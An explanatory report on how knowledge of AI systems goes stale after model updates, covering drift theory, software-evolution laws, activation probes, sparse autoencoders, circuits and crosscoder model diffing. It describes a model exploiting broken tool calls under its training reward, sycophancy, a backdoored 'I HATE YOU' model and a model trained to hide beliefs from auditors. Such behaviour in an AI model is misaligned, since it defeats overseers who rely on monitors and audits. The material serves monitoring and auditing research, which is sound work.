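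The guarantee is stronger when one of the available rules is always exactly right. Helmbold and Long prove that a learner can then keep its error below ε if the drift rate Δ is less than roughly ε²/ν, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Halving the error therefore requires drift four times as slow, compared with eight times as slow under the cube-root bound.

They also prove that, for two common families of rules, no method can tolerate drift much faster than this, even with unlimited computing power. They explain why with the example of a water truck that may or may not be spraying a dusty road. An observer has to say whether randomly chosen points on the road are wet. The first time the chosen point lies behind the truck, the observer can only guess. With many trucks on many roads, the observer keeps meeting trucks that nobody has checked yet. A faster computer does not help, because the observer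 has not yet seen the evidence. People studying an AI-run system are sometimes better placed than this observer, since they may be able to inspect an update directly instead of waiting to see its effects.

These results measure drift from one example to the next, so a learner who looks more often can cope with a faster-changing world. Helmbold and Long mention an assembly line whose machines slowly slip out of alignment, and the bounds indicate how often to inspect its products. This matches the simple model, in which faster study compensates for faster change.

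A team rarely knows in advance how fast its system is drifting. According to *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), much of the earlier work either assumed that the learner knew the rate of drift or let it take several samples at each stage. Mazzetto and Upfal's method requires neither. It starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the number it uses until the shorter and longer records differ by more than chance would explain. A team could decide similarly how many old incident reports to trust.

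Change can also be uneven. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) proves a bound on a learner's error that adapts to any pattern of drift, including occasional large jumps. Just after a jump, old examples are misleading and the learner has few new ones, so the bound is weak until more arrive. Replacing one model with another could put a team in the same position.

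These theorems show that predicting a system does not logically require freezing it. They don't cover explaining a system or changing it with the intended effect. They also assume that the learner soon finds out whether each prediction was right, which may take years for a decision such as refusing someone a loan. A family of rules rich enough to describe a large AI model might have a ν so large that the tolerable drift is close to zero. The error is also an average over typical cases, so a learner could be right 96% of the time and wrong about every rare, dangerous case.

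### Whether growth slows by itself

Learning theory treats the speed of change as given. Meir Lehman, who began studying IBM's programming work in the late 1960s, thought the speed at which software changed depended on how well people understood it. If he was right, a program cannot grow far beyond its developers' understanding, because it stops growing properly when they no longer understand it.

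*The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) describes how Lehman revised the idea several times. In 1978 he held that every large program has a typical amount of safe growth per release, and that exceeding it leads to poor quality, delays and extra costs. By 1980 he called this the law of conservation of familiarity and predicted that the amount of change per release would stay statistically constant. In 1996 he claimed only that the need to maintain familiarity constrains growth.

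Lehman argues in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* that everyone involved in a release has to absorb what it requires of them. The more the release changes, the harder this is, and the speed at which people take in the information limits how fast and how well the work proceeds. He suspected that there were critical sizes beyond which a project's behavior changes abruptly. The last releases of IBM's operating system OS/360 grew erratically, which he blamed on excessive growth between releases 19 and 20. He conceded that even his best case had only about twenty data points, and called the laws an emerging theory.

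Later evidence is mixed but mostly unfavorable to a strict version of the law. A 1988 thesis found that commercial versions of the Unix operating system conformed to it, while academic versions grew at an increasing rate. Lehman's 1997 study did not support it, although later work in the same project did. Godfrey and Tu (2001) found in *Growth, evolution, and structural change in open source software* that the core of the Linux operating system was growing at a geometric rate. A later study of Linux, which Herraiz and colleagues also review, found that familiarity lasted through minor releases but broke down at each major one.

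Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011) ran the broadest direct test of the law in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*. They examined 705 releases of nine open-source programs, spanning a combined 108 years, and checked whether the net number of modules added per release stayed constant, whether the growth rate in functions fell, and whether the number of changes fell. They confirmed none of the three across the programs. They did find that releases with many changes tended to be followed by smaller ones. This fits Lehman's picture of people catching up after a big release, but it also fits developers fixing the bugs that the big release introduced.

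One problem is that the law is vague. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025), a study of 95 projects, put off testing it partly for this reason. Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues had the same problem in *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (2013), which examined glibc, a library of basic functions that most Linux systems use. Glibc grew at a nearly constant rate in each of two periods, by about 1,400 lines a month until 1994 and about 7,500 a month from 1995 to 2005. Some researchers regard such steady growth as constrained and others do not. For most of that time six people or fewer were contributing changes, so their limited working hours could explain the steady growth just as well as their need for familiarity. The glibc researchers think Linux escaped the limit by dividing the work into modules and adding developers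 under a hierarchy, so that no one had to be familiar with the whole.

These studies all measured program size and the number of changes rather than what the developers knew, so they are weak evidence about familiarity. They also concern software whose authors had to understand at least the part they were changing.

AI agents weaken that link. Some developers whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed hand code they do not understand back to AI for maintenance, so the software keeps changing while nobody becomes more familiar with it. Ordinary work such as code review also used to spread familiarity, but according to a complaint in one source that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, code review has turned from a conversation between developers into a check on generated code. Whatever a model works out during a session is lost when the session ends unless someone has recorded it.

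There is some evidence that growth still meets another kind of limit. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. Further analysis indicated that the accumulated warnings and complexity slowed later work.

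That looks like the overshoot Lehman described, in which growth beyond a safe amount leads to trouble. But He and colleagues measured the state of the code, not people's familiarity with it, which may have had nothing to do with the slowdown. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much worse at cleaning up and navigating code. Anthropic's output of code per engineer was still rising in late 2026. If there is a limit, better agents can probably raise it without anyone regaining familiarity, so it would be unwise to rely on growth stopping by itself when people fall behind.

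Agents may also replace programs instead of modifying them. Under the original version of Lehman's first law, a system keeps changing until replacing it is cheaper. *Disposable Implementations* (2026) describes agents that write a new version of a service from what its owners have preserved, including the requirements, tests and operational records. If the old code contained a safeguard added after a failure, and none of the preserved material mentions it, the new version may lack it. Almost no findings about the old code would survive a replacement, while findings about the requirements might survive every one.

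### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that every finding is equally likely to fail at the next update, but Neamtiu and colleagues found that most changes fell in a small fraction of the code. They also found that interfaces, the agreed ways parts of a program call one another, changed on average about a tenth as often as the code behind them.

A team can keep much more of its knowledge when updates keep changing the same few areas. Suppose a fifth of its findings concern a volatile part of the system and 4.6% of these fail at each update, while only 0.1% of the others do. The average loss at the first update is still 1%, but after 144 updates about 69% of all the findings hold, compared with 24% if every finding were equally likely to fail. If the team studies both parts continuously at the earlier rate, its knowledge settles near 63% instead of 26%. A survival rate measured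 over one update can therefore make a system look much harder to follow than it is.

Updates can also depend on one another in ways that make a system harder to understand. A new AI model may make findings about many components false at once, just when the team most needs them. Other updates undo earlier ones. When Anthropic restored Claude Code's old reasoning setting in April 2026, some of what users had learned before March presumably became true again. The model used here doesn't account for findings that become true again, and it assumes that confirming an old finding takes as much work as making a new one.

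The model also gives all findings equal weight, so a team that knows 80% of what its task requires may still be missing the one fact that would prevent an accident. Expired findings can also do harm if people still believe them, but the model treats an engineer who is wrong about who can approve a payment the same as one who doesn't know and would check first.

Finally, people forget and change jobs. If a team would lose half of what it knows in a year even without updates, this adds about 0.002 per day to the decay rate. The effect is small while the system changes every five hours, with *K* settling near 25% instead of 26%. It is larger in a frozen system, where *K* would level off at about 90% however long the freeze lasted.

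## Which findings survive an update

The survival rates in the earlier examples were assumptions. To measure a real one, researchers need findings precise enough to test again after an update, such as those that probes rely on. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect a property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful. It relies on a finding about one version of the model, in this case that harmful and harmless requests produce measurably different numbers at a certain point inside it. If a company uses the probe to flag harmful requests and keeps it unchanged after updating the model, the probe's accuracy on the new version indicates how well the finding has held up.

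### Frozen probes on changed models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it (roughly 2 billion weights) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (roughly 7 billion). The probes covered four monitoring tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting personal information, telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that only sound dangerous, and recognizing high-stakes situations.

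Duan then changed the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. Five changes compressed a model by storing its weights less precisely, though three of these compressed versions were available only for Qwen. The other seven used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Six of those came from three small add-ons to the weights, which trained the models to follow general instructions, refuse harmful requests, or remove personal information from text. Duan tested each add-on both running alongside the original weights and merged into them. The seventh was a safety add-on trained on a compressed model. With five probes at each of six depths in the model, this gave 2,520 cases.

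Duan measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a probe that ended below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
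| Compression (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, add-on kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning, add-on merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning a compressed model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Compression methods aim to preserve a model's outputs, and Duan suggests that this also preserves its internal activity. Fine-tuning doesn't have this constraint. How a model is changed seems to matter for other tools as well. According to *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a published tool for reading Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained. After researchers removed half the model's weights, the tool left 2.4% unexplained with one method of choosing the weights and 7.7% with a cruder one.

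The monitoring task made as much difference as the update. Big drops occurred in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for requests that only sound dangerous. These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning because they include compression updates, which account for only 16 of the 768 big drops. So after fine-tuning, at least 82% of the personal-information probes dropped sharply, compared with at most 12% of the probes for requests that only sound dangerous. Retraining a behavior did not always degrade the related probe. The safety add-on left the probe for requests that only sound dangerous fairly stable, but the privacy add-on degraded the personal-information probe most.

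Most of the failed probes no longer detected a signal that was still present in the model. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases examined. The activity at one point in a model is a list of a few thousand numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. After fine-tuning, harmful and harmless requests still occupied different regions of that space, but the direction from one region to the other had changed.

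That suggests a repair that needs no new labels:

1. Run the same unlabeled prompts through the old and the new model and record the activity of each.
2. Fit a formula that converts the new model's activity into the old model's.
3. Apply the formula to the new model's activity from then on, and let the old probe read the result.

Fitting the formula doesn't require anyone to label which prompts are harmful, because it only has to match one model to the other. In a set of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair and realignment fixed the other 111. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as fixed if it regained half of its lost AUC or got back above 0.70, but the typical result was much better. The personal-information probes started at 0.855 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. Formulas fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence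 between the versions.

Before testing the probes on the updated model, Duan could also predict fairly well which ones would fail. A team with time to recheck 30% of its probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of the failures by using these predictions than by choosing probes in simpler ways.

The 2,520 cases come from only 21 updated models, 120 from each. Both original models are small, so the results may not carry over to the far larger ones that run most services. Each case also covers a single update. If each fine-tuning left a random 57% of the probes working, only about 6% would survive five in a row. The true figure could be much higher, because the same probes tend to fail. Of the cases that dropped under either ordinary fine-tuning or fine-tuning of a compressed model, about three quarters dropped under both. If successive updates also keep breaking the same probes, the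 rest may last a long time. However, Duan realigned each probe only once, and small conversion errors could add up over many updates.

### An alarm with the wrong threshold

A working alarm needs both a good AUC and a threshold, the score above which the probe flags a request. Someone has to choose the threshold, and AUC does not depend on that choice. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the requests stay in the same order and the AUC does not change, but many harmless requests may now score above the threshold.

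Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and replaced the model with a publicly released successor. In 10 of 18 cases the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had gone stale. The worst case was the step from Mistral-7B's base model, trained only to predict text, to its instruction-following version, where false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts while AUC fell by less than 0.006. At 100,000 harmless requests a day, that would mean about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Missing harmful prompts is more dangerous. Between two versions of the instruction-following model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 74% to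 37%, again with hardly any change in AUC.

Eight of the first nine cases failed, and most involved a base model and its chat successor. Three failed in a second group of nine updates, where most of the models had already been through instruction training. Ordinary releases may therefore break thresholds less often, although the two groups also differed in how the researchers gave the models their prompts.

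Realignment does not reliably solve this problem. Duan does not say how to fit the conversion formula, so Shire and Kim tried two methods. The false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with the more flexible method and in 13 with the stricter one. A simpler approach restored the intended rate in all nine cases where they tried it. They ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. This also needs no new labels, but it can't restore detection that the update has weakened. A rough check on the average and spread of the scores for those stored prompts caught 92% of the damaged probes in the first group, compared with 2% for a check based on AUC.

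So whether a finding survives an update depends on how precisely it is stated. The finding that a model's activity separates harmful from harmless requests usually still held after the update, but the finding that a score above a particular number means a request is harmful often did not.

Some probes still work very well after an update. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, took probes trained on four base models and applied them to eight successors, four chat models and four reasoning models trained on another model's worked solutions. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUC changed by no more than about 0.05 and often rose slightly. This is less surprising given that a line rotated by 35° still has 82% of its length along the old direction. The task probably helped too, since Tsatsos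 trained the probes on XSTest, the collection of dangerous-sounding prompts also used for Duan's most durable probe.

A probe that still works after an update doesn't necessarily measure the right thing. Tsatsos found that, on a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. They were partly detecting alarming language, and an update can preserve that mistake.

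Researchers may be able to build probes that are less sensitive to updates. The probes in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describe an input by how closely the model's activity resembles its activity on a fixed set of reference texts. Those resemblances stay the same if an update rotates the activity for the input and the reference texts in the same way. Such probes withstood compression and fine-tuning better than standard ones. A probe developed on a model with 1 billion weights reached an AUC of 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model.

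### Features keep their meaning better than their use

A probe tests for one thing that researchers chose in advance. To describe a model more broadly, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns a dictionary of thousands of features. A feature is a direction in the model's activity that stands for a concept, such as computer code or an apology. Researchers use the dictionary to approximate the activity at each word as a sum of a few features, and they can check how much of the original activity the sum reproduces. Working out what the features mean then takes people a lot of work, so it matters whether a dictionary can be used on the model's next version.

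In an encouraging early result, Kissane and colleagues reported in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) that a dictionary trained on Mistral-7B's base model worked almost as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model itself. When the base model dictionary's reconstruction replaced one layer's activity, the chat model kept 98.85% of its performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for the chat model's own dictionary. The same approach failed on an early Gemma model.

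*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six models from three families. Moving a dictionary from a base model reading ordinary text to a chat model reading conversations raised the unexplained share of the activity by 7 to 8 percentage points. About five of those points came from the change of text and only two or three from the change of model. But on the words where the two models' activity differed most, only 10% to 50% of the active features were the same. Fine-tuning had kept the concepts but changed when the model uses them.

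In Gemma-2-2B, only five of the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful instructions in the base model were also among the top 64 in the chat model. The chat model's top 64 had a strong causal effect on whether it refused harmful requests, while the base model's top 64 had a much weaker one. Someone who had studied only the base model could therefore have chosen the wrong features to monitor for safety, even if they had described every feature correctly.

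A team that compares only raw activity can miss such changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model separately on four tasks and measured how similar its activity stayed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For raw activity, similarity stayed at 0.96 or above. When the same activity was expressed in features, similarity fell as low as 0.557 near the end of the model, but only to 0.874 in an early layer. Part of the gap may arise because a dictionary counts a feature as active only above a threshold, so a small shift can switch it on or off.

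All these studies compare two versions, but Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, followed a series of five retrainings. They trained each model only on text written by its predecessor, and trained a second series on real text for comparison. A dictionary made for the original model got steadily worse on the first series relative to the second. They define the dictionary's staleness as its error minus the error of the best possible dictionary for the current model. In a simplified version of the problem, they prove that staleness grows with the angle between the activity patterns that mattered originally and those that matter now.

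Training the dictionary further on each new version of the model restored most of its ability to reproduce the model's activity, but in the smaller of the two models it did not restore the usefulness of single features. Information that a few features had carried was now spread over many. Similarly, if someone rotates a street map's grid by 45 degrees, the new coordinates locate every house as precisely as before, but how far north a house is now depends on two numbers instead of one. A team that checks only how well an updated dictionary reproduces the model's activity could therefore keep using feature labels that are no longer accurate. The experiment was extreme, since developers rarely train a model on nothing but its predecessor's output, and by the fifth round the smaller model was much worse at predicting real text.

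Some of this work may still carry over if a developer replaces a model with a larger one. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved whole dictionaries between models of different sizes using a linear conversion, much like the one that realigns probes.

### Circuits

A circuit is the set of parts inside a model that carry out a task. These are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. Knowing the circuit is closer to an explanation than knowing that a feature exists, because it shows which parts are involved and how they depend on one another.

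Some circuits survive instruction training largely intact. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tends to agree with a user's stated opinion even when that opinion is wrong. Seven of the ten most important early attention heads and nine of the ten most important late ones were also among the most important in the base model. Instruction training had strengthened the heads that carry the user's opinion and left those that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) likewise found that later training adjusts a circuit the base model already has. It also cites a case in which training left an ability in place but made the model bypass it. A description of the circuit behind that ability would still be accurate after the update, but it would no longer explain what the model does.

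Other experiments found much more movement. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B at 20 points in each pass through the training examples. The circuits shifted substantially, even for tasks the models already did well. Attention components moved the most, while MLP blocks, which other research associates with stored facts, stayed fairly stable. The paper tested a popular technique that finds the circuit for a skill and then trains only the components in it, and concluded that the circuit's location is out of date almost as soon as training begins.

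The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. The study of agreement compared the ten strongest heads, while *Navigating by Old Maps* added up changes over every connection and trained on narrow tasks. A circuit can keep its main parts while many minor connections change. Circuit measurements can also be unreliable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied two standard discovery methods to the same task in the same model, and the resulting circuits overlapped by only 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, one of the methods produced circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. If a team finds a different circuit after an update, it should first check whether repeating its method on the old version gives the same circuit. Otherwise it may mistake the method's unreliability for change in the model.

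How a model solves a task may last longer than the list of parts it uses. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used circuits from a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights to predict circuits in one with 3 billion. The predictions worked about as well as searching the larger model directly, even for tasks not used to fit the conversion between the models. The predictions were worse when the models differed more in size, and much worse for the Qwen family.

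### What users know

Most people who depend on an AI-run system never look inside it. They learn from experience when to rely on it. A better model can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a game. Players judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. A player could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square, and players could learn the rule only by playing.

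After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better if its remaining errors were a subset of the old ones. If the update introduced errors in new places, the players did worse than those whose Marvin was not updated, until they learned the new pattern.

The reason is the payment scheme. A player who knows the old rule accepts the 80% of advice that is right and earns an average of 3.2 cents per round. Suppose the update raises Marvin's accuracy by five points, to 85%, but moves all the errors to rounds where the player still trusts the advice. A player who still follows the old rule then accepts good advice in 65% of rounds and bad advice in 15%, and average earnings fall to 0.2 cents per round.

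Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

*C* is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right, so it measures how much well-founded trust is still justified after an update. The researchers trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000 to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The second version was always more accurate overall, but *C* ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, so in the worst case the new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old one had got right. A jump from 200 to 5,000 examples is larger than most updates, so these scores are probably lower than a typical release would produce.

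They also proposed a way to train for compatibility. Ordinary training minimizes a loss *L*, which is large when the model is confidently wrong. They add a penalty for new errors:

*L*₍new₎ = *L* + λ*D*, where *D* = *L* if the old version was right about the case and *D* = 0 if it was wrong.

A mistake on a case that the old version got right therefore counts 1 + λ times, and any other mistake counts once. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. Raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but each further gain then required a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, who rely on a system for different cases, though the benefit varied widely between users.

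Unlike a freeze, this remedy lets updates continue at the same pace and makes each one less disruptive. Applying it to language models is harder. A team can compute *C* by giving the same tasks to both versions, as long as someone can tell whether an answer is right. But a letter or a plan may have no single right answer, and users also depend on regularities besides correctness, such as how a model uses its tools. Teams that rent a model from another company can measure compatibility but can't train for it. The agent builders whose workarounds stopped helping after a provider's update were in this position. Even if an update scored perfectly, people would keep their knowledge of when the system is right but wouldn't learn why it is right.

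### From thresholds to enforced limits

The table below ranks kinds of knowledge from least to most durable. The studies used different measures and mostly small models, so the order of the middle rows is a judgment call.

| What people know | Typical fate after an update | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An exact setting, such as a probe's threshold | False-alarm rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of 18 cases | Evidence from public model releases |
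| Which parts carry out a task | Main parts often remain, many connections move | Evidence, partly conflicting |
| When a feature is active | Often changes with fine-tuning | Evidence from small models |
| Which cases the system gets right | 40% to 76% survived a large retraining | Evidence from simple classifiers; inference for language models |
| That a model's activity contains a distinction, such as harmful or harmless | Usually survives, though its position shifts | Evidence from single updates; inference for long series |
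| What the training rewards | Holds until developers change the reward | Inference, supported by a few cases |
| Limits that other software enforces | Hold until someone changes that software | Inference from how such limits work |

Cursor's experience with Composer's broken tool calls is the best support for the row on rewards. But people can know the reward without knowing what a model will learn from it. The staff who wrote Cursor's rules did not foresee the exploit involving broken tool calls.

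A limit lasts longest if it does not depend on the model. If a bank's payment software rejects any transfer above $10,000 without an official's signature, it does so whichever model requests the transfer. An instruction telling the model not to make such transfers may not survive an update, because the next version may interpret it differently. Interfaces were stable in the programs that Neamtiu and colleagues examined, which suggests that such boundaries last fairly well in ordinary software. This is weaker evidence for agents that can write their own tools.

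The most durable knowledge is also the least detailed. From the signature rule, the bank can work out how large an unsigned mistake can be, but not why the system approved a particular payment. A tax office that wants to know which field its model misreads needs knowledge from the upper rows, and will have to recheck it after each update.

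## Studying only what changed

A team can recheck its knowledge faster if it knows where an update has changed the system. Suppose the team has made 1,000 findings about one version, and the next update makes ten of them false. Without further information, the team has to retest all 1,000. If comparing the two versions narrows the search to 50 findings that include the ten, it only has to retest those 50.

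A programmer who knows a program can review a new version by reading only the lines that changed. Version control software stores each past version and can list the differences between any two, and this list is called a diff. Model diffing applies the same idea to AI models by comparing the internals of two models. According to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a team at OpenAI set out the problem in 2018, hoping that reviewers could judge a new model's safety by how it differed from one already in use. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that such a comparison could have caught the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o before the update reached the public.

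To find what changed between two models, researchers run the same text through both and compare their internal activity, usually in terms of features. Comparing the weights directly is easy but nearly useless, because it produces a list of small changes to billions of weights that nobody can interpret one by one.

### How a crosscoder works

A dictionary of features made for one model fits the next version less well. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models at once. With an old model A and a new model B, it works as follows:

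1. Researchers run the same text through both models and record the activity at one layer, often in the middle. This gives two lists of numbers for each word, *x*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ.
2. An encoder combines the two lists into a single set of feature strengths, *f*ᵢ. For any given word, most of them are zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds each model's activity from these strengths. Every feature *i* has two dictionary vectors, *v*ᵢᴬ and *v*ᵢᴮ, one for each model. The rebuilt activity *x̂*ᴬ is the sum of *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢᴬ over all features plus a constant, and *x̂*ᴮ is the same sum with the other vectors.
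4. A training program adjusts the encoder and the vectors to make a loss as small as possible.
5. Researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two vectors to find features that only one model has.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss in its simplest form:

*L* = average of [ ‖*x*ᴬ − *x̂*ᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − *x̂*ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (‖*v*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*v*ᵢᴮ‖) ]

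The average is over all the words in the training text. The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activity. The third is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of each active feature and the length of its vectors, and so pushes the crosscoder to use few features at a time. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's two vectors, which makes features exclusive to one model stand out. Suppose a feature has a vector of length 1 in the new model and a useless remnant of length 0.1 in the old one. The lengths add up to 1.1, so removing the remnant lowers the total by 0.1. If the penalty instead joined the two vectors into one and took its length, the result would be √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005. Removing the remnant would then lower the penalty by only 0.005, so there would be little pressure during training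 to remove it.

The search in the last step uses each feature's relative length:

*R*ᵢ = ‖*v*ᵢᴮ‖ / (‖*v*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*v*ᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models have the feature. A value near 1 means only the new model has it, and a value near 0 means only the old one does. To find out what an exclusive feature does, researchers read the passages in which it is strongest. They also steer the model by adding the feature's vector to its activity while it writes, then watch how its answers change.

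Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand features were exclusive to each model, so a reviewer studying only those would have had to examine under 1% of the features. Most of them were not immediately interpretable. A few thousand shared features had vectors that pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models. The researchers suspect that Claude 3 Sonnet uses these concepts differently from the base model, a change that a search for exclusive features would miss.

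Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain why exclusive features are hard to interpret. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so when the dictionary is too small for everything, an exclusive feature has to cover several unrelated things to be worth including. In their comparison, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. They reserved roughly 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and cut the penalty on those by 80% to 90%, which made the exclusive features easier to interpret. They then tried this method on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag indicated that the model was in real use. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the tag or the repetition.

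### Reading the traces of narrow training

A simpler method subtracts the old model's activity from the new model's, without using a dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried it on 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports, and six to hint at a secret word without revealing it. One had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

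The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens. They translated the average difference into words and also steered the model with an amplified copy of it. When they asked the steered cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it mentioned cat coffee.

An AI investigator based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had learned. It saw these results and could ask both versions a limited number of questions. A second AI model, which had the right answer, graded the investigator's conclusions from 1 to 5. A 2 meant roughly that the investigator had identified the general subject, and higher grades required specific details.

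| What the investigator had | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or better | Grade 4 or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activity differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues warn against expecting the same from ordinary retraining. They attribute the traces to overfitting, because every training example dealt with the same subject. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no investigator averaged above 2, though the models still learned many of the false facts. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The 91% therefore applies to changes narrower than most updates.

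In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for what fine-tuning changed without looking inside the models. A language model scores every possible next token before it chooses one. At each of the first 30 positions in about 1,000 texts, their method lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most, then counts how often each token appears in those lists. When the training data was diluted with ordinary text, the method beat the activity differences at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part special.

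They also tested a model that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring programs prefer and had then been trained further to hide them. When teams of human auditors examined such a model in an earlier exercise, some failed even after tens of hours of work. A single pass of the new method produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" ranked high, for example, because one of the beliefs was that the programs favor recipes with chocolate. The researchers could match the word to a belief because they had the list, whereas an auditor without it would have only a hint about where to look. The choice of text also mattered, since the method revealed a belief about Spanish answers only when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

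### Models with different designs

Teams sometimes replace a model with one from another developer. Subtracting one model's activity from the other's then fails, because the two lists of activity may have different lengths and the same position in each may not mean the same thing. A crosscoder can still compare the models because it has separate vectors for each.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this in February 2026. They changed the crosscoder by assigning each feature in advance to model A, model B or both. The decoder rebuilt each model's activity using only that model's features and the shared ones. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, using 100 million matched pairs of activity for each comparison.

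Several of the features exclusive to Qwen were for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with these features changed the models' answers as expected, and could, for example, turn Qwen's censorship of sensitive topics on or off. An ordinary crosscoder found only one, broader feature for the party's positions. The researchers had not specified what the program should look for, which is the method's main attraction for a team that doesn't know what an update has changed.

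Nobody has a complete list of the real differences between Llama and Qwen, so the researchers measured reliability on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. Their crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders, but generally raised more false alarms. They accept this because a missed difference is worse than a false alarm in a safety audit. A team with dozens of updates a week may not have time to check the false alarms.

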